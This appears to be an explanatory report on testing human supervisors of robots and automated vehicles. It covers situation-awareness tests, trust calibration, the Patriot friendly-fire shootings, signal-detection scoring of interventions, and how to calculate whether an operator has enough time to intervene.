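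In the second round of tasks, people with higher SAGAT scores tended to get their robots closer to the target, with a correlation of about 0.6. Their ratings of their own awareness were not significantly linked to performance. Wattearachchi and colleagues focused on the second round partly because it had more significant correlations, so the 0.6 figure is probably somewhat inflated. They also report a negative correlation between SAGAT scores and self-ratings but interpret it as positive, so it is unclear from the study whether people knew how aware they were.

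The timing of the pauses affects what the test measures. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) used random intervals of one and a half to two and a half minutes so that participants could not prepare for the next pause. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of people supervising fleets of drones, paused the simulation once during normal flight and twice during satellite-navigation errors. It asked participants what had caused the automation to stop on particular drones, something an operator must know before choosing a remedy. If a robot can fail without triggering an alarm, some pauses should also come during such failures.

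The method does not require a full simulator. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (2026) tested people who were moving around a room with a real robot. The researchers whited out the participants' headset displays, told them to stand still and paused the robot. They then asked where the robot was, how it was moving and which part of the room it would enter next.

SAGAT has more evidence of validity than other measures of situation awareness, but it interrupts the work, and its questions can teach operators what to watch for. A good score does not guarantee good performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate association between situation awareness and performance, which may be an overestimate if studies with weak results were less likely to be published.

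The score also depends on how busy the operator is. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) found in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* that awareness fell by about 20 percent as workload increased in a task with unmanned vehicles. Bainbridge's argument about vigilance suggests that long quiet shifts could lower awareness too. A simulator test with a moderate workload might therefore overstate the awareness of an operator whose real shifts are mostly quiet.

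### The Delft study of feelings and steering

It would be much easier to ask operators to rate how well they understand the robot and how much they feel in control. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such ratings match what people do. Twenty-four drivers, aged 23 to 36 and mostly from Delft University of Technology, used a driving simulator with a virtual reality headset. The car kept to 50 kilometres per hour on a two-way country road and had to overtake slower traffic. The drivers had a steering wheel but no control over the pedals.

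Each driver completed one trial of manual driving, then eight with automated steering, four in each of two modes. In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation turned the wheel at the same time. The driver could feel the automation's force through the wheel, and the automation could sense the driver's. In traded control, the automation steered until the driver applied more than a small force, then gave up control completely. It began to take over again once the driver had eased off for more than a second.

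Every automated trial contained a silent failure, in which the automation followed a path that crossed a motorcyclist's and no alarm sounded. The car would hit the motorcycle unless the driver intervened. The researchers had warned the drivers that the system was still in development and might cause collisions.

Shared control led to better interventions. Drivers intervened more often, reacted faster, used less peak force and kept a longer minimum time to collision with the motorcycle. The study found no difference between the modes in how much the driver and automation steered against each other, how often drivers reversed the wheel, how smooth the journey was, or how far the car strayed from its planned path.

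After each automated trial, drivers rated statements such as "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle" from 1 to 10. George and colleagues had predicted 15 links between these ratings and the driving data, but the analysis confirmed only one.

| What drivers rated | What the researchers expected higher ratings to go with | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| I had sufficient control | Faster reactions | The opposite: higher ratings went with slower reactions |
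| I had sufficient control | Less peak force, fewer wheel reversals, a smoother path, a longer time to collision | No link |
| The car understood me | Less steering against each other | The expected link |
| The car understood me | Fewer takeovers | No link |
| I understood the car | Less steering against each other, fewer wheel reversals | No link |
| We were working together | Less steering against each other, less peak force, fewer wheel reversals, fewer takeovers | No link |
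| I felt responsible | More takeovers, a path further from the planned one | No link |

The one confirmed link somewhat weakens the case for using ratings as evidence of understanding. The automation followed a prerecorded path and did not adapt to anybody, so it never understood the driver. The rating seems to reflect how little the wheel resisted. A manufacturer could presumably improve that rating by adjusting the steering force, without making the car any better at recognising motorcycles.

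The result for reaction time is more worrying, because drivers who felt more in control should have intervened sooner. Feeling in control may have made them complacent. George and colleagues doubt this because shared control produced both faster reactions and, in an exploratory analysis, higher ratings of control. That comparison does not rule out complacency, because their analysis had already adjusted for the steering mode, and complacency could still have slowed drivers within each mode. They also suggest that drivers who reacted late may have felt they were doing more because they had to make larger corrections.

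The study leaves open the possibility that understanding helps. It did not test whether the drivers could predict the car's behaviour, so "I understood the car" measures only how well they thought they understood it. With 24 drivers, the analysis could easily have missed modest links. Most of the driving measures were averages or totals for a whole trial, although the important moment may have lasted only a second or two. Every automated trial also included a failure, which gave drivers a good reason to stay alert that they would not have on an ordinary road.

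At the end, drivers described in writing what had affected their sense of understanding and control. Some wrote that gentle forces on the wheel helped them understand what the car was about to do, while jerks and badly timed manoeuvres made it harder. Two researchers independently checked these answers for 57 factors and agreed on only 38 before discussing the rest. If only one examiner marks operators' explanations, a colleague could disagree with the marks to a similar extent.

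George and colleagues suggest that organisations could adapt their method to test drivers and remote operators. They add that the automation in such a test must support human control, or the test would measure how well people cope with a bad design. Assessors can probably use the ratings most safely to find problems worth investigating. A high rating for control should not count as evidence that the operator can intervene.

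### When the maker does not know the limits either

Written and prediction tests depend on someone knowing the right answer. The makers of a learned system can list the conditions in which it worked or failed during testing, but they may have little idea what it will do in other conditions. The yard truck's manufacturer, for example, might never have tested the truck with a low, empty trailer.

Tests on familiar tasks may not reveal these limits. *RoboDyna* (2026) is a set of simulated tasks for robot policies, the learned software that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The best policy succeeded in 14 percent of attempts on combinations of variations that were new to it. Twelve people who controlled the robot remotely succeeded in 50.2 percent, so the tasks were hard but not impossible for the robot's body.

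People nearby can create further difficulties. *HARP-Bench* (2026) tests robots around simulated humans. One policy emptied a bin without a collision in 21 percent of attempts when a person was present, and in 16 percent when the person interrupted it. Both figures are low and the difference is small, but a manufacturer that tested a robot only in an empty workspace would have little basis for telling operators how it behaves around people.

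Operators can learn which conditions the manufacturer has tested, including which combinations. A truck that has passed tests in rain and in darkness may not have been tested in rain at night. The correct answer to a written test question about such a case is "nobody has tested this", and a good operator would treat it as outside the operating limits. Examiners should include some questions of this kind, because trainees who have only seen questions with definite answers may learn to give a definite answer even when there isn't one.

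The manufacturer can also teach operators the known classes of failure. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) analyses the errors of thirteen general AI models controlling robots and traces them to weaknesses in four abilities: understanding what is in an image, locating it in space, writing code that handles the geometry, and reasoning about physical action. An operator who knows these classes can look for signs of them in a new situation without having seen that exact failure. The list needs updating because newer models make fewer basic visual mistakes, so an operator trained on last year's version may be watching for the wrong errors.

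Some robots can also signal how confident they are. Someone has to check that this signal tracks the robot's performance before operators learn to rely on it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes a simple check. The researchers calculated the robot's average uncertainty on each task, ran each task many times, and compared the ranking of tasks by uncertainty with their ranking by success rate. A rank correlation of −1 would mean that success always fell as uncertainty rose.

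Even a good warning signal will miss some failures. The monitor in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) raises an alarm only when the robot's observations look unfamiliar and its planned actions are also unusually uncertain. It predicted 91 percent of failures in the researchers' tests. Another version needs only one of these signs, so it catches more failures, and sooner, but raises more false alarms. Operators need to know which version they have and that some failures will come without a warning. An examiner can test this by showing them a failure for which the monitor raises no alarm.

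Manufacturers may get better at finding a robot's limits before deployment. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes a learned simulator that predicted how six robot policies would perform in 90 sessions each. Its estimated success rates had a correlation of 0.98 with the real ones. This could make testing much cheaper, but the yard operator could not use an accurate average to predict which trailers the truck will miss.

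### Can people predict the failures of learned robots?

In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether information about a robot controlled by a foundation model helps ordinary people predict what it will do. They recruited 112 people online and used results and videos from real robots doing 16 kitchen tasks, such as moving a pot from a sink to a stove. Before each video, participants saw up to four pieces of information: the robot's estimated success rate, its most likely failure, and the success rate and typical failure for a similar task. They then rated how confident they were that the robot would succeed.

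Only the estimated success rate for the task itself made people's predictions more accurate, and they were still right only 61.9 percent of the time. The robots succeeded in about 66 percent of attempts on average, so predicting success every time would have been right slightly more often. The scoring may explain part of the shortfall, because it counted a neutral answer as a prediction of failure. But the "estimates" were actually the measured success rates, and a robot's own estimate would probably be less accurate and help less.

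Most participants found descriptions of failures useful, although the descriptions did not improve their predictions. Such descriptions may still help in training, because a supervisor who knows that a robot tends to grasp the wrong bottle knows what to watch for, though not how often the mistake will happen. The experiment measured only whether people could predict success or failure, so it could not detect this benefit. In a small follow-up without a prediction test, 14 people who watched a real robot put soup cans on a shelf also valued all four kinds of information.

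Operators also have to recognise a failure when they see one. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed 326 people videos of a robot arm that was meant to put a disposable plastic bottle in the bin. Before each video, participants bet two dollars of their payment on the robot or on a coin toss, which gave them a reason to predict carefully. A person secretly controlled the arm, so the experiment shows how people judge failures that a trained robot might make, but it didn't test a trained robot.

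When the arm failed to grip the bottle or froze, people became much less willing to bet on it. When it smoothly threw away a reusable flask instead, their willingness hardly changed, and 42 percent of those who saw this thought the robot had succeeded, even though the bottle was still on the table. The evidence that the type of failure affected the bets was statistically weak, but the fact that many people missed the error is relevant to learned robots, which can carry out the wrong action without visible hesitation. The yard truck would look equally competent as it drove towards the trailer at a steady speed.

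An examiner can test for this by mixing recordings of smooth but wrong actions with recordings of successes and asking the operator after each one whether the robot did what it was supposed to do.

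## How operators over-estimate and under-estimate a robot

A supervisor who over-estimates a robot intervenes late or not at all, while one who under-estimates it intervenes needlessly or leaves it switched off. A knowledge test with a single mark doesn't distinguish these errors, although they need almost opposite corrections.

### Misuse, disuse and calibrated trust

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) names the behaviours that result when operators over-estimate or under-estimate automation. Misuse means relying on automation too much, so that the operator monitors it poorly or makes biased decisions. Disuse means neglecting or rejecting automation that would have helped. The paper also describes abuse, in which designers and managers automate a task without enough thought for how people will perform afterwards.

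An operator's estimate of a robot does not always determine what they do. A yard operator who over-estimates the truck may still stop it in time because a site rule requires a halt at every crossing. People also take over for reasons that have little to do with the robot. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) lists misjudging the manual alternative as a cause of both misuse and disuse. A driver who judges the car accurately will still take over needlessly if they over-rate their own driving.

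*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) places trust between an operator's beliefs about a machine and their behaviour towards it. It defines trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you stand to lose something. Trust guides people most when a machine is too complex for them to understand completely, as learned software usually is.

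Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Lee and See call too much trust "overtrust" and too little "distrust", and give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for a day or more before running aground. By contrast, some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

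A supervisor's trust in a robot needs to fit each situation, not just be right on average. Suppose a yard operator rates their trust in the truck at eight out of ten in every situation. That might be about right overall, but it would not help the operator decide when to watch more closely. Lee and See therefore add two properties to calibration. Resolution is how much a person's trust changes when the machine's capability changes. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function, mode or moment. An operator with good specificity would trust the truck with forklifts and distrust it with flatbeds.

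Researchers in human factors have pursued calibrated trust since the 1980s, and *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) points out that calibrating trust requires measuring it, which is difficult. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), trust calibration and appropriate reliance are different ideas, but researchers measure them in largely the same way, for example by counting how often people follow a machine's advice. An assessor cannot tell from such a count whether people followed the machine because they trusted it.

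### Thirty minutes without a mistake

A long run without failure is probably the most important reason operators over-estimate a reliable robot. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, studied this on a test track with 106 Volvo Cars employees who did not work on automated driving. Each person supervised a car that steered itself and followed another car at up to 70 kilometres per hour. The automation drove almost perfectly for half an hour. Then the car in front swerved and revealed an obstacle, either a full rubbish bag or a car-shaped balloon, about three seconds before the test car would reach it.

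In the first experiment, 30 drivers received only brief instructions to supervise, and the car braked for the obstacle by itself. Six drivers steered away. More than a third of the drivers looked away from the road for over eight seconds at least once during the drive, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

The other 76 drivers had a car that did not brake for the obstacle but reminded them to watch the road. Sixteen of them read a two-page manual about their duties and the car's limitations. The other 60 had half an hour of training, with videos, in which they were told explicitly that the car did not detect objects on the road. Half of them also received reminders to keep their hands on the wheel.

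The reminders kept people's eyes on the road, but 21 of the 76 drivers (28 percent) hit the obstacle while looking at it. Of those who read the manual, 31 percent hit it, compared with 27 percent of those who had the training. Nine of the 30 drivers with hands-on-wheel reminders crashed, compared with seven of the 30 without them.

Most drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to act or had realised too late that it would not. One had been about to steer but thought the car would go round the bag. Some said they trusted the car because it had kept its lane and distance steadily, which is poor evidence that it would avoid a bag. On average, drivers who crashed after being trained or reading the manual rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 out of 7, compared with 3.8 for those who did not crash.

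Drivers gave their ratings after the event, so some may have been justifying a crash. They also knew they were in a study, with two test leaders in the car and an obstacle that was safe to hit. No experiment had a group that drove by hand, so it is unclear how many attentive drivers would have hit the bag anyway. But most people with the same three seconds avoided it easily, which suggests that expectation mattered.

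The May 2026 simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* compared manual driving with Level 2 driving, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. When a hazard turned into a real conflict, drivers acted later, and with less time left before a collision, when supervising the automation than when driving manually.

### Names, manners and authority

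A robot's name can raise expectations before an operator has seen it work. Tesla sells a system called "Full Self-Driving" that drivers must supervise. One user interviewed for the 2024 study *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* described a drive home that went fine until the car almost drove into a building.

The effect of a name on trust is difficult to isolate. The first group of Volvo drivers were told they would ride in a "self-driving car" and rated their trust at about 6 out of 7. The second group, whose manual called it a "Supervised AD-car", rated theirs at 4.3 on average. But the first group's car had just braked for the obstacle, which was a good reason to trust it regardless of its name.

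Human-like behaviour can have a similar effect. Lee and See review evidence that people respond to computers socially and that the wording of advice affects whether they accept it. Dominant users tend to prefer software that tells them they should "definitely" do something, while submissive users tend to prefer more tentative wording, even though the wording does not affect the accuracy of the advice. A yard truck that announced its manoeuvres in a calm, confident voice might gain trust in the same way.

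The best-known experiment on trust in a robot during an emergency used a robot that seemed to have authority. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes how Paul Robinette and colleagues recruited 42 volunteers, mostly students, without telling them the purpose of the study. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", controlled by a hidden researcher, led each of them to a conference room. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway they had come in by.

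All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. In follow-up trials, some people followed it even after an experimenter had said it was broken. People questioned its directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

The researchers suggested that the robot had become an authority figure. There are other explanations, several of which they acknowledged, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*. The volunteers may have realised they were in no danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to finish the experiment. The back exit was also a real exit, so choosing it was not unreasonable.

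The volunteers had no training and no duty to supervise the robot, so the result applies more directly to bystanders than to operators. It still gives assessors a reason to be careful with tests run in calm conditions, because people in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency did not trust a robot that made mistakes.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Trained operators can over-estimate a machine too. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American units using Patriot, a system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and an American F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three aircrew. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the campaign, including nine against real missiles.

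Hawley, who studied the shootings for the Army Research Laboratory, concluded that the conditions for automation bias existed before anyone fired. Operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify what it was tracking, but operator training did not include this information. The organisation's culture emphasised reacting quickly and "trusting the system without question". The Army's board of inquiry criticised training that relied on "rote drills" instead of high-level judgement, and thought the system too lethal for crews with so little preparation. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

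Other official accounts broadly agree. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had weakened. Britain's defence ministry said the troops were inexperienced, relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped them identify the Tornado, according to The Register (2004).

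The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the defence secretary, explained that the Army had trained Patriot crews to trust the software because a heavy missile attack would require a largely automatic response. But in 30 days of fighting, the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The training did not suit a war in which almost everything in the sky was friendly.

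Better-trained crews might not have prevented the shootings. The Defense Science Board found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly and that Patriot batteries had weak links to other units. A crew that doubted the classification may have had few ways to check it. Hawley warns against blaming the operators, who largely did what the Army had trained them to do. *Machine Failing* (2024) places more responsibility on procurement and software development, and argues that a better organisational culture in the Army would not have prevented the malfunction.

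These explanations are compatible. The original mistake came from the software, poor communications made it hard to detect, and the training gave crews little reason to look for it. An assessor who had examined only the crews would have found the training problem but missed the problems with the software and communications.

The training problem persisted for years. A later U.S. Army Research Laboratory report describes a unit preparing to test new Patriot software in 2005 and 2006. Its soldiers completed the training events but did not meet the performance objectives. In fiscal year 2010, the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, still judged that the system's complexity had "exceeded the current operator capabilities and training".

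CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre, found that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

### One bad failure, or many false alarms

An operator can start to under-estimate a robot after a single failure that they remember vividly. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) cites a 2021 meta-analysis in which failures reduced trust about 1.5 times as much as successes increased it. If that ratio applied to every event, two successes would more than make up for one failure, and an operator's distrust of a reliable robot should soon fade. The distrust could last much longer if the operator switched the robot off in response, because they would then see no more successes.

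Experiencing a failure does not always make people cautious. The 16 Volvo drivers who had read the manual were in a car that drifted into the next lane 15 minutes before they reached the rubbish bag. Six of them did nothing about the drift, and five of the 16 later hit the bag. Victor and colleagues suggest that experience of one kind of failure may not prepare people for another, or that trust may recover within 15 minutes. A yard operator who saw the truck clip a kerb might likewise watch its steering more closely but learn nothing about flatbeds.

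False alarms are a more persistent cause of disuse. Designers usually set alarm thresholds low because they don't want to miss a dangerous event. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) describes the same choice in software that looks for underwater mines in sonar images, which raises many false alarms so that it overlooks few mines. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, operators who experience frequent false alarms may respond more slowly and less often, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Earlier warnings can make this worse because, as *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* notes, the sooner a system gives a warning, the more likely the danger is to go away by itself.

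Evidence is mixed on how strongly people react to unreliable warnings. In experiments from March 2026, *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* found that participants ignored warnings whether or not they were fairly reliable. Some of the earlier studies it reviews found that compliance fell as false alarms increased, while others found little change. One found that people who ignored an unreliable system suffered less when it missed a hazard.

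An operator can under-estimate one part of a robot and over-estimate another. If the yard truck's obstacle alarm goes off for every puddle, the operator may learn to ignore it. When it then goes off for a person, the operator fails to stop the truck, and the record looks the same as if they had trusted the truck too much. This operator needs an alarm with fewer false warnings, and telling them to be more sceptical of the truck would not help.

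### Takeovers that do harm

Needless intervention can be dangerous as well as inefficient. A truck that stops suddenly may shed its load or cause a vehicle behind to hit it. A surgeon who takes over halfway through a delicate movement may complete it less accurately than the robot would have. In the Patriot campaign, all nine missile engagements appear to have succeeded, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. A crew that had stopped trusting the system altogether might have failed to intercept one of them.

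The moments around a takeover deserve attention. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) examined 6,206 takeovers on real roads in which drivers were staying in their lane or following another vehicle. In 2,031 of these, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. The shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before it in 78.5 percent of cases. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

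The study shows that after a driver takes over near another vehicle, the safety margin often keeps falling for a short period, and a driver who takes over for no reason goes through that period for no benefit. These figures do not show that taking over caused the danger, because the gap was already shrinking and might have shrunk further if the automation had stayed on. The study also did not separate necessary takeovers from needless ones.

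Deciding whether a takeover was needless can also be hard. In the 2024 interview study, a driver was waiting to turn right while a woman stood at a crossing. The driver predicted that the car would drive toward her when the light changed, and it did. If the driver had taken over a second earlier, an observer would have seen a car behaving perfectly and a driver who seemed too nervous. In such cases, an assessor needs to find out what the robot would have done next, perhaps by replaying the recording in a simulator.

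### Separating bias from ability

Asking operators whether they know about automation bias is not enough to measure these errors. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) warn in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that a checklist can confirm that someone was warned about over-reliance without showing that oversight works. One alternative they describe is to record whether people monitoring a system detect its errors and override them correctly.

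Signal detection theory provides a way to score such a test. It separates how well a person can tell failures from normal operation and how readily the person intervenes. The calculation uses two proportions:

- H, the hit rate, is the share of the robot's real failures that the operator stops.
- F, the false-alarm rate, is the share of correctly handled encounters in which the operator stops the robot anyway.

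The function z converts each proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 0.50 becomes 0, while 0.90 becomes about 1.28 and 0.10 becomes about −1.28. The operator's ability, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

An operator who is equally likely to stop the truck whether or not it is failing has a d′ of zero. The operator's bias is

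c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A positive c means that the operator is reluctant to intervene, and a negative c means that they intervene readily.

Suppose the yard truck has 1,000 encounters with obstacles and would mishandle 20 of them. Operator A stops the truck in 90 percent of those 20 encounters and in 10 percent of the others. A's d′ is 1.28 − (−1.28), or about 2.6, and A's c is zero. The table compares A with two colleagues.

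| Operator | H | F | d′ | c | Failures missed, out of 20 | Needless stops, out of 980 | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.6 | 0 | 2 | 98 | 90% |
| B | 0.70 | 0.02 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 6 | about 20 | 97% |
| C | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.6 | −0.8 | 0.4 | 294 | 71% |

The three operators are equally good at telling failures from normal operation. B waits for strong evidence before pressing the button, as someone who over-estimates the truck would, while C presses it at the slightest doubt. An assessor who looked only at the share of correct decisions would choose B, even though B misses the most failures. Someone who never pressed the button would score even higher, with 98 percent correct.

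A low d′ would call for a different response. If an operator cannot tell a truck that is about to stop from one that is not, telling them to intervene more often will reduce missed failures only by adding needless stops. The operator may need a better screen or more knowledge of how the truck fails.

The bias score measures behaviour but not its cause. B may believe the truck can cope with everything, or may know its weaknesses but worry about how the shift manager will react to delays. An assessor can check by giving B a prediction test on the same scenes, with no penalty for stopping the truck. If B predicts the failures correctly, the working conditions are probably the problem.

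### Which error to tolerate

The choice between these operators depends on how bad a missed failure is compared with a needless stop. Replacing A with B would avoid about 78 needless stops but add four missed failures, or roughly 20 stops avoided for each extra failure missed. Replacing A with C would catch another 1.6 failures but add 196 needless stops, or about 120 extra stops for each extra failure caught. B is best only if a missed failure is less than about 20 times as bad as a needless stop. C is best if it is more than about 120 times as bad, and A is best in between.

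In the freight yard, a missed failure could kill the worker behind the trailer, while a needless stop might waste a minute. An assessor there should tolerate C's errors much more readily than B's, even though C would delay the yard by about five hours per 1,000 encounters.

That preference assumes that stopping the robot is safe. It is much weaker for a car in fast traffic, and it may reverse for a missile-defence system, where holding fire can be fatal. The assessor should agree on how heavily to weigh each kind of error before seeing anyone's results. Otherwise it would be easy to choose weights that favour the operators already employed.

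Even where stopping is safe, C may not stay this cautious. About 94 percent of C's stops would prove needless, so C might come to see them as mistakes and become more like B. Managers who resent the delays could encourage that change.

### Why rare failures make the hit rate hard to measure

The 1,000 encounters provide plenty of information about needless stops but very little about missed failures. If A stops the truck in 98 of the 980 encounters that the truck handles correctly, the 95 percent confidence interval for A's false-alarm rate is about 8 to 12 percent. If A stops the truck in 18 of the 20 failures, the interval for the hit rate is about 70 to 97 percent. The hit-rate result is almost consistent with an operator as reluctant to stop the truck as B or as cautious as C.

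Even a perfect score would not show that the operator stops every failure, because an operator with a true hit rate of 90 percent would stop all 20 failures about one time in eight. The formula for d′ also gives no usable value for a perfect score, because z(1) is infinite, so analysts have to adjust the counts slightly.

Making the truck safer also makes it harder to tell whether its operators can catch the remaining failures. If the manufacturer reduced failures from 20 to two per 1,000 encounters, even B would have about a 50% chance of stopping both, so the yard would have almost no evidence of its operators' ability.

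Records from ordinary work may also leave out some failures. If the truck passes close to an undetected trailer without hitting it and the operator notices nothing, the records may not show the miss. The Patriot figures have a similar gap. Two of 11 engagements is 18 percent, and two in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, but neither figure measures how well crews caught the system's mistakes. Measuring that would require the number of times Patriot misclassified a friendly aircraft and the crew held fire, which the Defense Science Board's public summary does not give.

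Assessors can stage failures to get a larger sample, but frequent failures make people more alert, as they may have in the Delft driving study. The hit rate will therefore probably be higher than on a quiet shift.

A single hit rate can also hide a dangerous gap in what the operator knows. The two failures that A missed might have been unrelated lapses, or they might have been the only two flatbeds in the test, in which case A's hit rate for flatbeds was zero.

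## Whether the operator has enough time to intervene

An operator can know that the yard truck fails to detect low trailers, be willing to stop it, and still press the button too late. This happens when the time required to intervene exceeds the time available. The time available runs from the first noticeable sign of trouble to the last moment when acting can still prevent harm. The time required is the time the operator needs to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act, plus any delay in the communication link.

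### The nuclear regulator's method

The nuclear power industry has a well-developed method for this comparison. *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852), a 2007 guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, covers what plant staff do by hand after a fire. For example, they may have to leave the control room and reopen a valve that the fire has closed, to keep the reactor safely shut down. Companies that want to rely on such actions in place of certain fire barriers at older plants have to convince the regulator that staff can finish in time.

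The plant calculates how long the fire would take to cause the outcome the action is meant to prevent. Someone then times a crew demonstrating the action, from the first indication of a fire through the diagnosis, the trip to the valve and the check that turning it has worked. If the crew finishes within the time available, the action is "feasible".

A "reliable" action must meet a higher standard than a feasible one: different crews must be able to repeat it dependably under varying conditions. A crew that succeeds in one of three attempts has shown that the action is feasible but not reliable. Likewise, a video of one operator stopping a robot in time would show only that stopping it in time is feasible.

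Actions tend to take longer in a real emergency than in a demonstration, which has no smoke or frightened staff. The NRC therefore expects plants to allow extra time for locked doors, stiff handwheels, protective clothing and differences between people. It also warns against making the demonstration easier by choosing only recently trained crews or gathering the tools beforehand. An expert panel concluded that doubling the demonstrated time would be enough, so an action that took 10 minutes in a demonstration would need 20 minutes available. The guide offers this factor of two as an illustration and does not require it.

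The method needs some adjustment for robots. In the guide, a short time is "tens of minutes, at most", and a simple pass-or-fail comparison may not be possible in that time frame because crews and fires vary too much. The yard operator has only seconds, so an assessor needs to know how widely operators' times vary as well as how long one operator took.

### Seven seconds in the freight yard

Suppose the truck travels at 5 metres per second (18 kilometres per hour), and the trailer becomes visible on the operator's screen when it is 40 metres ahead. The brakes slow the truck at 2.5 m/s², so it needs 5 metres to stop. It must start braking within the first 35 metres, which it covers in seven seconds. In general,

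time available = d/v − v/(2a)

where d is the distance at which the obstacle becomes visible, v is the speed and a is the braking rate.

Several things have to happen in those seven seconds:

- Noticing: the operator looks at the right picture and sees the trailer.
- Understanding: the operator realises that the truck is not going to stop for it.
- Deciding: the operator judges that stopping the truck is better than waiting.
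- Acting: the operator reaches for the button and presses it.
- Link delay: the pictures reach the office late, and the stop command takes time to reach the truck.

Understanding the situation may take the operator the longest, because the truck would keep its speed at first even if it had recognised the trailer. If the truck normally starts braking 15 metres before an obstacle, an operator who waits to see whether it brakes has only two seconds left when the truck passes that point. An operator who knows that the truck may not recognise low trailers can press the button as soon as one appears. This knowledge gives the operator about five more seconds, far more than anyone could gain by pressing the button faster.

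Now suppose that trials with the yard's operators give a median time required of four seconds, link delay included, and that 95 percent of responses take eight seconds or less. Human response times usually spread further on the slow side than on the fast side. Analysts often describe them with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. The spread of that curve, σ, is ln(8/4)/1.645, or about 0.42, because the 95th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.645 standard deviations above its middle. The share of interventions that come too late is then

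1 − Φ(ln(time available / median) / σ)

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a point. With seven seconds available, ln(7/4)/0.42 is 1.33, and about 9 percent of interventions come too late.

An operator can be fast enough on average and still sometimes respond too late to prevent a collision. In this example, the average response takes 4.4 seconds, well within the seven available, but five percent of responses take longer than eight seconds. By then the truck has covered all 40 metres and hit the trailer at full speed.

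Training that cut the median to 3.5 seconds but left the 95th percentile at eight would reduce the share of late interventions only from about 9 percent to 8 percent. Training that left the median at four seconds but cut the 95th percentile to 6.5 would reduce that share to about 3 percent. An assessor who compared only the averages would choose the first, less useful training because its average would be slightly lower.

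Brief delays on the radio link also reduce the time the operator has to intervene. One extra second of delay would leave six seconds for everything else and raise the share of late interventions to about 17 percent. The assessor should therefore measure the delay where the yard's signal is weakest, at the busiest time of day.

### What takeover experiments have found

The four and eight seconds are assumptions that a real assessment would have to replace with measurements. Most of the published evidence comes from drivers taking back control of automated cars. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving*. The studies' mean take-over times averaged about 2.7 seconds but ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds.

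People took over faster when the situation was urgent, when the car alerted them with a sound or vibration, and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. They were slower when they were holding a device or doing something else that needed their eyes. Studies with longer average takeover times tended to find more variation between drivers, so when the average is slow, the slowest drivers are usually further behind it.

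The yard operator gets no alert and may not have had to stop the truck for months, so the average time from these experiments is probably too short for silent failures. It also measures how soon a driver uses the controls, which can be before the driver understands what is happening. But pressing a stop button is easier than steering round an obstacle at speed.

*Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) measured how long 26 drivers in a simulator took to resume control at motorway speed when they could do so at their own pace, with no emergency ahead. The median was about 4.6 seconds when the drivers had nothing else to do and about 6.1 seconds when they had been reading. The slowest response took nearly 26 seconds.

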